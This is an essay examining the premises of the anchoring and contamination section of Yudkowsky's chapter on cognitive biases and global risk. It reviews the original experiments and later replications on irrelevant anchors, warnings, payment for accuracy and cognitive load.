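# Contamination effects: irrelevant anchors, warnings and estimates of global risk

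## What Yudkowsky's section on contamination argues

When people see a number before estimating something, their estimates tend to be closer to that number than they otherwise would be. Psychologists call this shift the anchoring effect, the number the anchor, and the quantity being estimated the target. Someone who values a house after seeing its list price may show the effect, but using the price may be sensible, since list prices usually bear some relation to what houses are worth. The effect is more puzzling in experiments where the number is irrelevant to the question. Chapman and Johnson (2000) give two reasons for preferring irrelevant numbers in *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, a review that reached print in 2002. If people agree that a number is irrelevant and it still moves their estimates, its influence is clearly a bias. A meaningless number also gives participants less reason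 to think the experimenter mentioned it as a hint.

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a chapter of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), to acquaint people who estimate the chance of human extinction with errors that psychologists had documented in ordinary judgement. The chapter draws on general cognitive psychology because, as Yudkowsky concedes near the end, there was no experimental literature yet on how people think about extinction in particular. One section of about three pages, "Anchoring, adjustment, and contamination", opens with an experiment using a spinning wheel and closes with a discussion of science fiction. It argues that "information that is visibly irrelevant still anchors judgements and contaminates guesses".

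### The wheel of fortune

In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment in which participants watched an experimenter spin a wheel of fortune, which stopped at a number. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, then estimated the percentage themselves. In Yudkowsky's account, the median estimate was 25 per cent among those who saw the wheel stop at 15 and 45 per cent among those who saw it stop at 65. Participants had good reason to disregard the number, since they had watched an apparently random device produce it. Paying them for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

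The anchoring index expresses the size of such an effect. It divides the difference between the two groups' estimates by the difference between their anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 15) = 20 / 50 = 0.4

An index of 0 would mean that the wheel had no effect, and an index of 1 would mean that estimates moved point for point with it. Here, estimates rose by four points for every ten extra points on the wheel. The low anchor of 15 is a harmless slip. It should be 10, the number in Tversky and Kahneman's own report and in Yudkowsky's blog post *Anchoring and Adjustment*. The 15 already appears in Yudkowsky's draft of August 2006. With the correct anchor, the index is 20 / 55, or about 0.36.

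Both groups in this comparison saw an anchor, so the index cannot measure how far either anchor moved people's estimates from what they would have said without one. Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), addressed this by first asking their questions to a calibration group that saw no anchors. They used the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers as the low and high anchors for everyone else. They could then convert each anchored estimate into a percentile of the unanchored ones, which let them pool a question about the height of Mount Everest with questions on quite different scales.

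Researchers who combine many studies often use another measure, the standardised effect size, written d, or g when corrected for small samples. It is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the spread of individual answers, usually measured by the standard deviation. For example, if a high-anchor group averages 45, a low-anchor group averages 25 and the standard deviation is 25, then d is 20 / 25, or 0.8. If the answers also follow a bell curve, about 79 per cent of the high-anchor group answer above the low-anchor group's average. When individual answers vary little, a shift of two points can give a large d even if the anchors are fifty points apart and the index is only 0.04.

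### Why a number might pull

Tversky and Kahneman explained the wheel result by insufficient adjustment. People start at the anchor and move away from it, but stop too soon, at the first value that sounds plausible. Someone who would believe anything between 25 and 45 per cent would stop at 45 when coming down from 65, and at 25 when coming up from 15. People can also supply the starting point themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and the median answer was 512. Students who saw the same product written from 8 down to 1 gave a median of 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. On the adjustment account, both groups multiplied the first few numbers and then raised the result by far too little.

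Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler later proposed the theory of selective accessibility, in which considering an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it, and those facts, rather than any sliding along a scale, shape the estimate. Yudkowsky describes one of the supporting experiments in *Priming and Contamination*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. People first judged whether Germany's average temperature was above or below 5 °C, or above or below 20 °C. Those who had considered 5 °C were then quicker to recognise words such as "snow", and those who had considered 20 °C were quicker with words such as "sun". If the theory is right, people should be able to correct themselves by considering the opposite, that is, by listing reasons why the anchor is wrong.

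The 2008 chapter attributes anchoring to adjustment. But in *Priming and Contamination*, Yudkowsky uses adjustment mainly to explain cases where people generate the first number themselves, and attributes most other anchoring to the priming of compatible thoughts and memories.

### How people meet the number

The wheel's number was a "compared anchor", the term used here for a number that people must judge the target against ("more or less than 65?") before they estimate. It was also a transparently random anchor, because people could see that chance produced it.

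Outside a laboratory, hardly anyone is asked to make such comparisons. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, therefore asked whether anchoring occurs without them. For example, someone who has just written down a friend's street address, 3459, might guess that more physicians practise in town than if the address were 63. Wilson and colleagues called this basic anchoring, in which a person has attended to an uninformative number but nobody has asked them to compare it with the target. An incidental anchor is a number that is merely present in the surroundings, like the one on a player's shirt, and involves even less contact.

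Chapman and Johnson caution that similar effects from different procedures may not be the same phenomenon. A strong effect found when people are asked to compare an anchor with the quantity they are estimating is therefore weak support for a claim about numbers they only see in passing.

### The argument, premise by premise

Yudkowsky builds on five claims about experiments and draws a sixth from them.

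1. Visibly irrelevant information shifts estimates. The main source is the wheel of fortune. Yudkowsky adds a 1997 study by Strack and Mussweiler in which absurd dates for Einstein's first visit to the United States pulled estimates as strongly as believable ones.

2. Almost any information can do this. Here the citation is to Chapman and Johnson. As an example Yudkowsky gives a finding by Brian Wansink and colleagues (1998) that shoppers buy more soup under a sign reading "Limit 12 per customer".

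3. People deny being influenced. Yudkowsky relies on Wilson and colleagues, most of whose participants reported that the anchor had not affected them.

4. Payment, instructions and real-world settings help little or not at all. For payment the source is again Tversky and Kahneman, and for real-world settings the soup study. For instructions to avoid the anchor it is an unpublished Stanford manuscript of 1981 by George Quattrone and colleagues. Wilson and colleagues had also tested forewarning, that is, telling people about the anchoring effect and asking them to avoid it, but Yudkowsky cites them only on denial.

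5. Mental load makes the effect worse. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (1988) had people rehearse a string of words while they worked, and Gilbert and Osborne (1989) asked for quick answers. Yudkowsky accepts Gilbert's explanation that the extra task interferes with adjustment.

6. So fiction contaminates thinking about global risks. Yudkowsky cites no experiment for this and argues by extension: if a brief look at a number does so much, a whole book or film should do more. The name for the resulting error is generalization from fictional evidence, which means treating a story as if it were a historical case.

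The last step depends mostly on the claim that almost any information can contaminate a judgement, since a film seldom supplies a figure for anyone to adjust from. The findings on denial and on instructions answer the objection that sensible people know fiction when they see it. Yudkowsky grants that they do, at least consciously, but holds that the knowledge does not protect them. He writes in the chapter's conclusion that people in these experiments err because they do not know how to do better, so telling them that the survival of humankind depends on the answer would not help any more than payment did.

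Yudkowsky also applies anchoring to risk in a second way, which doesn't involve irrelevant information. The chapter opens with an imaginary expert on Substance P, an explosive that would wreck the planet if a strong enough radio signal reached it. The expert's best guess for the critical strength is 4,000 terawatts. Asked for limits, the expert is 99 per cent confident that the threshold is above 500 terawatts and 99 per cent confident that it is below 80,000, and calls 10 terawatts impossible. On the adjustment theory, the expert started from the best guess and moved outwards only until the values began to sound improbable, which made the range too narrow. According to Yudkowsky, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an early and influential attempt to estimate the probabilities of nuclear accidents in the United States, questioned its experts in the same way. Because the anchor here is the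 expert's own considered opinion, the warning about narrow ranges could hold even if random numbers and films had no effect on estimates.

### Where the word "contamination" comes from

Yudkowsky writes that the wider effects "became known as contamination effects" and refers the reader to Chapman and Johnson. But their review is about numerical anchors, and they mention "contaminating effects" only in passing, in the closing paragraph. The term has an older source. In 1994 Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke used "mental contamination" for an unwanted influence on judgement, emotion or behaviour that arises because mental processing is unconscious or uncontrollable. Wilson and colleagues restated the conditions for escaping it in a 1996 paper. A person must be aware of the bias, be motivated to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over the response to correct it.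 The phrase "contamination effect" also appears in that paper, in a warning that some of the participants read.

The attribution to Chapman and Johnson may have arisen because the 2002 collection that printed their review placed it under the heading "Anchoring, Contamination, and Compatibility", a few chapters before a new piece on mental contamination by Wilson, David Centerbar and Brekke.

For Wilson and Brekke, an influence contaminates a judgement if the person would rather be free of it. In *Priming and Contamination*, Yudkowsky instead counts as contamination any effect that material has on estimates or decisions when it is uninformative, known to be false or irrelevant. Chapman and Johnson make a narrower claim than the phrase "almost any information" suggests. They state that some uninformative numbers produce no anchoring effect, and that the effect depends on particular features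 of the anchor, the target and the task.

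## Which irrelevant numbers shift estimates

Anchoring is easiest to produce when an experimenter asks people to compare the anchor with the target. On one of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions, the median answer was 800 miles among people who saw no anchor, 300 among those who first considered a low anchor, and 1,500 among those who first considered a high one. Yudkowsky's first two premises hold only if anchoring also occurs when the number is plainly irrelevant, and with almost any information.

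### Absurd dates and true statements

Strack and Mussweiler's *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997) reports the experiment behind Yudkowsky's Einstein example. In it, 67 students at Würzburg answered eight factual questions, each after comparing the answer with an anchor. Plausible anchors lay about one standard deviation from the average unanchored answer, and most of the absurd ones lay more than ten away. The instructions described the anchors as randomly selected. Across the eight questions combined, answers were higher after high anchors than after low ones, and absurd anchors shifted answers at least as much as plausible ones.

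The paper's appendix gives the average answer to each question, and the results there are much less tidy. These are the averages that followed absurd anchors:

| Question | Low anchor | Average answer | High anchor | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's first visit to the US | 1215 | 1922 | 1992 | 1928 |
| Leonardo's year of birth | 300 BC | 1811 | 1952 | 1633 |
| Aristotle's year of birth | 25,000 BC | 1150 BC | AD 1832 | 140 BC |
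| Gandhi's age | 9 | 50 | 140 | 67 |
| Antarctic winter temperature (°C) | −210 | −60 | 45 | −37 |
| Altitude of Ulm (m) | −1,700 | 490 | 10,500 | 558 |
| Length of a whale (m) | 0.2 | 21 | 900 | 142 |
| Length of the Elbe (km) | 25 | 285 | 45,000 | 10,125 |

On the Einstein question, anchors 777 years apart shifted the average estimate by only six years, an anchoring index of less than 0.01. The believable anchors, 1905 and 1939, shifted it ten years in the wrong direction. Estimates of Leonardo's birth date also moved in the wrong direction. The effect on the Elbe question was huge, but each average rests on only about seventeen answers, so a few enormous guesses could account for it. The pooled result supports the claim that absurd anchors can shift estimates, but the Einstein question, which Yudkowsky chose as his example, is one of the worst illustrations of it.

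Klein, Ratliff and colleagues asked participants in 36 samples four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), also known as Many Labs 1. The difference between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups ranged from d = 1.17, for the distance between San Francisco and New York, to d = 2.42, for the number of babies born in the United States each day. All four effects were statistically significant in every sample.

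However, Klein and colleagues left out the comparison question. As *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out, they instead gave participants a true statement, in effect that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet. Anyone who would have guessed 1,500 feet ought to change their mind on hearing that. About 15 per cent of unanchored answers lay beyond each of Jacowitz and Kahneman's anchors. If answers follow a bell curve, dropping the ones that participants now know to be false produces a d of about 0.7 alone. The observed effects are larger, so participants did more than rule out false answers, but they may have taken the figure as a clue to the right order of magnitude. Many Labs 1 therefore did not test whether irrelevant numbers shift estimates.

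The replication's values of d are large, but the essay compares the raw answers and finds a smaller shift than in 1995 on all four questions. Answers may have varied less in the replication, which would raise d. The original figure of 0.93 is also hard to compare because it comes from an average correlation across fifteen questions.

### The soup sign

Yudkowsky's evidence from outside the laboratory is the sign limiting customers to twelve cans of soup each, but that limit isn't obviously irrelevant. Shoppers may infer from it that the price is unusually good, that the shop expects to run out, or that other people buy a dozen cans at a time. A shopper who stocks up for one of these reasons may be wrong about the shop's motives, but is still treating the limit as information about the soup.

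*An Anchoring and Adjustment Model of Purchase Quantity Decisions*, the original paper by Wansink, Kent and Hoch, examines how promotions raise sales, and its argument doesn't depend on the numbers being irrelevant. In two field experiments and two laboratory studies, purchase limits, multiple-unit prices and suggestive selling could all increase the quantity people bought.

In 2018 Cornell University found that Wansink had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting research data, and journals have retracted more than a dozen of his papers. The soup paper doesn't appear to have been retracted or to carry an expression of concern, but that doesn't mean anyone has checked its data. The study deserves less weight than it had in 2008, and even if its numbers are sound, it provides little evidence about irrelevant information.

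### Social security numbers and dice

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard and a bottle of wine. The students said whether they would pay a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. A payment scheme gave them a reason to answer honestly. Students with higher digits offered more for every product.

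*Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* collects the attempts to repeat this. Bergman and colleagues (2010) got fairly similar results in Sweden with a very similar design. Li and colleagues (2017) used the last two digits of phone numbers at a Chinese university. Among the thirty students in their control group, higher digits seemed to go with higher offers for chocolates and perhaps for a novel, but not for wine. None of these relationships was statistically significant.

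Two groups of researchers set their anchors by rolling dice instead. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) rolled two dice in front of 79 students in Los Angeles for each anchor, and found no effect on the prices at which the students would sell. Ioannidis and colleagues (2020) asked people whether they would sell a bottle of wine for an amount between €0 and €9.90, also set by two dice. They wanted to test whether an auction would weaken anchoring, but they found no anchoring.

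Ariely and colleagues asked about buying, whereas the dice studies asked about selling and used visible dice. Either difference could explain the null results. In *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* (Chapman and Johnson, 1999), 47 students turned digits of their social security numbers into a dollar amount and then named the lowest price at which they would sell a lottery ticket. The ticket offered a 17 per cent chance of $287.10 and otherwise paid $18.51. Selling prices rose with the digits, with a correlation of 0.45. Selling therefore does not prevent anchoring, so the visible dice are a more likely reason for the null results.

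Even so, two null results from modest samples can't rule out a small effect. A commenter on the LessWrong essay reports that the statistician Andrew Gelman has generally found anchoring in classroom demonstrations, using slips of paper stating that a computer picked the number at random. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune also looked random, but they had rigged it to stop at only two values, and Chapman and Johnson remark that participants may have been suspicious. The wheel study also concerned a fact about Africa, while the dice studies concerned prices.

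Anchors affect the prices people give less, on average, than the early experiments suggested. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) combined 53 studies of what people would pay for goods or accept in exchange for them, and found a moderate correlation between anchor and answer.

### The anchor as a hint

Uninformative numbers, such as dice rolls and social security numbers, may shift estimates because people reasonably assume an experimenter mentions a number for a purpose. The LessWrong essay compares the situation to being abducted by aliens who ask whether they built their star drive more or less than 40 million years ago. Even someone who knew about anchoring would take the 40 million into account. If this explanation is right, people combine the hint with what they already believe, and rely on it more when they know less. That fits Many Labs 1, where the effect was largest for daily births,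 about which most people have little idea, and smallest for the distance between two famous cities. On this view, the resulting estimates are bad only because experimenters choose misleading numbers.

Chapman and Johnson's lottery experiment is evidence against this explanation, which predicts that only people who think the number means something will anchor. When asked, 34 per cent of participants said that the amount made from their social security number was informative, and the same share thought the experimenters wanted it to influence them. These participants anchored less than the rest, if anything. The correlation between anchor and price was 0.21 among them and 0.54 among the others, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

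A second experiment suggested the opposite. Students treated the last two digits of their social security number as a percentage, compared it with the chance that a Republican would win the 1996 presidential election, and then estimated that chance. Only 15 per cent of the 190 students in the analysis called the number informative. Those students' estimates rose by about 0.54 percentage points for each extra point of the anchor, compared with 0.18 for the other students.

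In both experiments, people who called the number uninformative still moved towards it. This is the best evidence against the hint explanation, though it depends on people accurately reporting their reasoning afterwards. Chapman and Johnson suspect that asking whether the number was informative led some people to say yes. Hints probably explain much of the effect when an experimenter supplies a figure that looks meaningful, and less of it when people produce the figure from their own documents.

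### Numbers that nobody asks about

Wilson and colleagues removed the comparison with the target, which also removed most of the suggestion that the number was a clue. In their first study, 116 students drew a slip from a bag that supposedly held a wide range of numbers, but every anchor slip read 1,930. Some students compared it with the number of countries in the United Nations and others with the number of physicians in the local phone book. All of them then estimated the number of UN countries, which was 159 at the time.

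Students who knew little about the subject gave higher estimates after seeing 1,930, even if they had compared it only with the number of physicians. Wilson and colleagues report effects as correlations, on a scale where 0.1 is small, 0.3 moderate and 0.5 large. The effect was 0.37 when students compared 1,930 with the number of countries and 0.25 when they compared it with the number of physicians, a difference too small to be reliable. Students who considered themselves knowledgeable showed no effect.

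The second study varied how much attention 549 students paid to the number. Each student received an identification number between 1928 and 1935 on a sticky note and copied it down. Some then checked the colour of its ink or whether it had four digits. Others checked whether it was above 100, or above a close value such as 1920. The last group compared it with the number of physicians in the phone book, which all the students then estimated. The effect was 0.48 for the comparison with physicians, 0.29 for the check against a close value and 0.16 for the ink check. Checking the digits had no significant effect. The overall trend supports the idea that attention matters, although it is odd that checking the ink colour had a larger effect than checking the digits.

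In the third study, students believed they were giving samples of their handwriting. Some copied thirty-five numbers close to 4,500, spread over five pages. Others copied four pages of words and one page of seven numbers, and a control group copied only words. The students then estimated how many current students at the university would get cancer within forty years, on a questionnaire that seemed to come from the medical school. Copying five pages of numbers raised the estimates, but copying one page did not. Chapman and Johnson describe the five pages as computations in their review, but simply copying numbers worked as well as counting up or down from a given number.

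This is weak evidence for a general tendency. The effect of the five pages was only 0.19 and barely statistically significant. The copied numbers had no significant effect on answers to four later questions in the same questionnaire, such as how many students would need treatment for alcohol problems. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the cancer estimate may have become a competing anchor, or that 4,500 was too far from sensible answers to those questions. If either explanation is right, a copied number can lose its influence within a single page.

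Noel Brewer and Gretchen Chapman retested basic anchoring in *The Fragile Basic Anchoring Effect* (2002). They found, as Wilson and colleagues had, that a number influences estimates more when people deliberately compare it with the quantity they are estimating.

Incidental anchors can shift estimates even when people aren't asked to consider them. In 2008 Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich showed people a football player and asked how likely he was to tackle the opposing quarterback in the next game. Estimates were higher when his shirt bore the number 94 than when it bore 54. In another of their studies, 207 people predicted what share of a new phone's sales would come from the United States. The average was 58.1 per cent when the phone was called the P97 and 51.9 per cent when it was called the P17 (d = 0.30).

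*Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated the phone study with 6,826 people. The averages were 49.9 and 49.0 per cent, a difference indistinguishable from zero (d = 0.04). Critcher and Gilovich had used paper questionnaires to prevent the digits on a keyboard from acting as anchors, so the replication included eleven sites that used paper. At those sites, the P97 group's average was slightly lower than the P17 group's.

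David Shanks and colleagues (2020) tested the same idea with prices and found no significant incidental anchoring, although ordinary anchors, which people are asked to compare with the value they are estimating, worked well in the same research. FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists both this work and *Many Labs 2* as failed replications of Critcher and Gilovich's finding. FORRT's *Seemingly incidental anchoring* also lists the work by Shanks and colleagues as a failed replication of a 2014 paper on what consumers will pay.

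Published studies had made the effect look more reliable, probably because journals mostly received or printed the successes. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021), a blog post, reanalyses the studies and finds that smaller samples reported larger effects, a common sign of selective publication. After correction for this, the estimated effect is close to zero. About 73 per cent of the published tests were successes, but the post estimates that only 6 per cent of all such tests would succeed, barely more than the 5 per cent expected by chance. One exception comes from auctions of 1,477 classic cars, where the price of each car was related to the price of the one before. However, bidders had presumably been following the previous price closely, and it was somewhat relevant because it was also for a classic car.

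A comment on the LessWrong essay contains a contrary anecdote from a forecasting workshop. The organisers printed a large number in the corner of half the question sheets and a small one on the rest, and the average forecast was roughly ten times as high in the group that saw the large number. There were only about a dozen forecasters, so one or two extreme answers might explain the gap, and the anecdote can't outweigh a null result from nearly 7,000 people.

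In 2005, Thomas Mussweiler and Birte Englich reported that numbers flashed too briefly for most people to see could act as anchors. According to FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring*, Lukas Röseler and colleagues (2021) ran two close replications, with large samples and plans registered in advance, and found no sign of an effect.

### What the number has to match

In their review, Chapman and Johnson set out several conditions for anchoring besides attention, including that the anchor should be on the same scale as the answer. In a 1993 study, Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch asked residents of Toronto whether they would pay either $25 or $200 to clean up some lakes. Residents who then guessed the average contribution said $14 after the low figure and $36 after the high one. Others, who had been asked about the same lakes and sums, guessed what percentage of residents would pay $100. They said 24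 per cent after the low figure and 29 per cent after the high one, which was not a reliable effect.

An anchor doesn't necessarily have a strong effect just because it is in the same unit as the estimate, either. Strack and Mussweiler asked students to compare the height or width of the Brandenburg Gate with either 150 metres or 25 metres, then to estimate the same dimension or the other one. Students who estimated the same dimension gave average answers of 82.5 metres after the high anchor and 30 metres after the low one. For those who estimated the other dimension, the averages were 45 and 32 metres. These figures come from very few people, but a similar test on Cologne Cathedral gave the same pattern.

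In another small experiment, changing the object being estimated reversed the effect. Students who considered a late date for Aristotle's birth placed Kant's birth earlier than those who had considered an early one. Wilson and colleagues' result with physicians and countries shows that an anchor can sometimes affect estimates about a different subject, but it may not, and the direction of the effect can vary.

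Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis in the journal *Management Science*, finds the same limits in a much larger body of work. It combines 2,601 effects, of which 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one, and puts the average at g = 0.825. The average remains large after corrections for publication bias. But the results vary far more than sampling error would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular kind of anchor. Effects were reduced or absent for random numbers, incidental numbers and anchors on a different dimension from the target. An earlier version, *50 Years of Anchoring*, adds a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, in which the effect was again weaker when the anchor and target were on different dimensions.

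Yudkowsky's first premise holds, except that the evidence is divided on numbers that people see generated by chance. The second premise is too broad, because the effect is strongest when people attend to the number, and when it is on the same scale as the answer and about the quantity being estimated. The number on the wheel of fortune met all these conditions.

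## Whether warnings, payment and effort protect people

Yudkowsky's next three premises are that people deny being influenced, that payment and instructions help little or not at all, and that mental load makes anchoring worse. Payment and warnings each meet only some of Wilson and Brekke's conditions for correcting a bias. Payment only motivates people to correct it. A warning can make them aware of the bias and perhaps its direction, but not of how far a number has moved their own estimates. Someone who would otherwise have said 30 per cent, and now feels inclined to say 45, can't tell that the number added 15 points.

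### Warnings

Wilson and colleagues tested warnings in the last of their five studies, with 408 students who said they knew little about the number of physicians in their town. A control group estimated how many physicians the local phone book listed. Eight other groups first copied an identification number of about 1,930 and compared it with the number of physicians.

Seven of those eight groups also read a warning that a number in people's heads can affect their later answers, and were asked not to let this happen. One group was not told the direction of the effect, and another was wrongly told that large numbers lower people's estimates. The other five were correctly told that large numbers raise estimates. Some of these five read the warning before they saw the identification number, and others read it after copying the number, after comparing it, or after giving an estimate that they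 could then revise.

Every anchored group gave significantly higher estimates than the control group. These are the averages that Wilson and colleagues report in their text:

| Group | Average estimate | Above control |
|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 219 | – |
| Anchor, before a late warning | 745 | 526 |
| Early warning, wrong direction | 641 | 422 |
| Early warning, correct, in general terms | 487 | 268 |
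| Early warning, correct, mentioning the ID number | 539 | 320 |
| The same warning, just after copying the ID number | 501 | 282 |

If students estimate 745 physicians without a warning, the anchor raised their estimates by 526. With a correct early warning, it raised them by 268 to 320, so the warnings may have removed 39 to 49 per cent of the effect.

Wilson and colleagues call the warnings unsuccessful, partly because no anchored group differed significantly from any other, but the warnings may still have had an effect. Each group had only about 45 students, their guesses varied widely, and a test that compares every pair of groups can easily miss a moderate difference. Two narrower comparisons showed significant differences. Students who read the warning after answering lowered their estimates, though not by enough to correct fully for the anchor. Students wrongly told that large numbers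 lower estimates gave higher answers than the three groups correctly warned before answering.

Some students may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, although Wilson and colleagues doubt this because the answers were anonymous. The average of 641 is also puzzling, because students who believed that the number had pulled their estimates down should have raised them, yet they ended up below 745. Either the averages are too noisy to support precise percentages, or any warning makes people more cautious about large answers. The study shows that warnings fail to remove anchoring, but it is poor evidence that they have no effect.

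Not knowing the size of a bias can also lead people to correct too much. Wilson and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment in which Strack and others used a task to bring certain character traits to mind, then asked people for their impression of someone. People who were reminded of the task moved their impressions too far from those traits. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people readily believe words can affect an impression, but can't believe that an arbitrary number would affect an estimate.

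Yudkowsky's source for the claim about instructions is an unpublished manuscript by Quattrone and colleagues, which is hard to evaluate. Chapman and Johnson also cite it as finding that warnings failed, but the published study by Wilson and colleagues is better evidence.

Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later argued that warnings do help when people supply the anchor themselves. For example, someone estimating the freezing point of vodka may start from 0 °C and work downwards, knowing that the answer is lower. In *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (2005), they reported that forewarning and payment both affected people's answers when they supplied their own anchor, but not when the experimenter provided it. The forewarning experiment had only 48 participants, at a train station near Boston.

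The finding on warnings has not replicated. Smith and Norris (2019), in *Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors*, repeated the experiment with three samples totalling 599 people. For the warning, participants read about an estate agent who values a house by thinking of the last one she assessed, and were asked to adjust their own answers. The warning slightly increased adjustment from self-generated anchors in one sample, made no difference in another and reduced adjustment in the third. It had no significant effect with anchors the experimenters provided.

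Kroworsch, Koeth and colleagues (2021), in *Results Report*, repeated a related experiment that Epley and Gilovich published in 2006. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists the 2021 study as a failed replication and quotes the team's conclusion that there is evidence against the benefit of forewarning. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024), in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, ran three replications with 657 people in total and found no evidence that a warning changed either type of anchoring. The two papers are not independent, because seven of the ten people behind the 2021 report also worked on the 2024 paper, but Smith and Norris reached a similar result separately.

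### Denials of influence

Wilson and colleagues also asked anchored students how much the number had affected their own answers and other people's. Students replied on a nine-point scale, where 5 meant no effect. In the second study, which varied how closely students attended to an identification number, 79 per cent chose 5 for themselves. In the third, where students copied numbers as handwriting samples, 86 per cent did.

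The estimates of students who denied being influenced suggest that many were wrong. In the second study, those who denied influence put the number of physicians at 322 on average, compared with 221 in the control group. In the third, students who denied influence expected 3,110 cancer cases if they had copied five pages of numbers, and 1,402 if they had copied one. In the study of warnings, those who denied influence gave an average estimate of 365, compared with 219 in the control group. Students in all three studies thought the number had influenced other people more than themselves. The warnings changed how much students thought others were influenced, but made no significant difference to how much they thought they were influenced themselves.

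However, students who reported being more influenced by the anchor tended to give higher estimates, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.30. They may have noticed the anchor's effect, or they may have seen that their answer was high and inferred that something had raised it.

People also deny an anchor's influence less often than Yudkowsky's premise suggests. When Wilson and colleagues offered a prize for accuracy in their fourth study, only 5 of 22 anchored students said that the number had no effect on them. Wilson and colleagues speculate that the prize made students think about how their answers might go wrong. The number still influenced the students' answers, even though most of them admitted its effect.

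### Payment for accuracy

The fourth study offered 58 participants, all from one social psychology class, the chance to win dinner for two at a local restaurant. For half the class, the prize depended on their answer to the physicians question, and for the rest it depended on a later question about varieties of rice. The anchor had a large effect on estimates of the number of physicians (a correlation of 0.45), and there was no sign that the prize reduced it. But with about fourteen students in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate reduction. The incentive may also have been weak, because only one member of the class could win.

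Chapman and Johnson list three other tests of incentives. Tversky and Kahneman found no benefit from payment, and neither did Chapman and Johnson in unpublished work on lotteries. William Wright and Urton Anderson (1989) paid people for accuracy and posted their scores publicly, and found a reduction in anchoring that was not statistically significant. Chapman and Johnson conclude that incentives reduce anchoring "very little if at all", which is close to Yudkowsky's premise.

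Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, offer a reason for these failures. They imagine someone who considers an anchor of 500,000 and then tentatively guesses that a buffalo has 520,000 hairs. An offer of payment might lead this person to reconsider, but the person has no idea whether 520,000 is too low or too high, and may even move back towards the anchor. If the anchor had been 10, the person would know to go up, and payment would be a reason to go further.

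Their experiments supported this account. Motivation to be accurate made people adjust further from an anchor when they were certain which direction to adjust, but not when they were uncertain. This held for both provided and self-generated anchors. Payment can therefore help, but only to a limited extent, because people who know the direction already know something useful about the answer.

Later studies disagree about whether payment reduces anchoring. The meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found weaker anchoring in studies that offered incentives, but those studies may have differed from the rest in other ways. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, which reports the preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, found that incentives had little or no effect. The experiment tested incentives more directly, so it is the better guide to the effect of payment itself. It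 also found that giving people directional information had little or no effect, but this doesn't rule out the finding by Simmons and colleagues that payment helps people who know which way to adjust.

### Mental load and lack of time

Yudkowsky's evidence that cognitive load worsens anchoring comes from Gilbert's work. In the 1988 study, people judged someone's character from their behaviour and had to allow for the person's situation. Those busy with another task allowed for it less. This resembles anchoring if the first impression counts as an anchor and the allowance as an adjustment. But Gilbert's work did not use numerical anchors in the usual way, and Chapman and Johnson call its relationship to ordinary anchoring experiments "somewhat unclear".

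Tests with numbers have given mixed results on whether mental load increases anchoring. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found that it did, whereas the three replications with 657 people found no evidence of this. Both results could be right if load has a modest effect that the smaller studies missed. The experiment with 1,968 people makes a modest effect more likely than none, but the premise is less secure than Yudkowsky's chapter suggests.

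He also cites a study in which people had to answer quickly. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested the same idea with numerical anchors. They first turned the theory of insufficient adjustment into a formula. Suppose a person moves away from the anchor in steps of size s, takes p seconds over each step, and stops after at most n steps. The distance covered after t seconds is then

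s × ⌊t / p⌋, up to a maximum of s × n

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number of steps. For example, someone who starts at 65 and takes up to four steps of five points, one every two seconds, will have reached 55 after five seconds and 45 after eight. Interrupting this person early should leave the estimate closer to the anchor.

Four preregistered studies with 898 people did not find that time pressure strengthens anchoring. The pooled correlation between the two was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086. But two of the studies provide little evidence on the question, because they did not produce ordinary anchoring at all. In one, 290 people marked the distances between cities on a visual scale, and their answers moved away from the anchors. In the other, 60 people chose between two possible counts of a letter they had seen in a grid.

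The other two studies are more informative. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers. High anchors produced estimates that averaged 1,629 km more than low anchors did when people had two minutes for thirty rivers, and 1,507 km more when they had no time limit. These two effects did not differ significantly. In the other study, 368 people answered questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman, some with a seven-second limit. The limit cut the average response time from 9.9 to 4.2 seconds without significantly changing the anchoring effect. The researchers had excluded 52 people who missed the deadline at least once, and the limit may have affected these people most. Even so, the results count against the claim that haste greatly strengthens anchoring.

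### What the two theories predict

If anchoring comes from insufficient adjustment, anything that keeps people adjusting should reduce it, including motivation and extra time, and cognitive load should increase it. If it comes from selective accessibility, trying harder won't help much, because the facts that come to mind already favour the anchor and people need to consider different ones.

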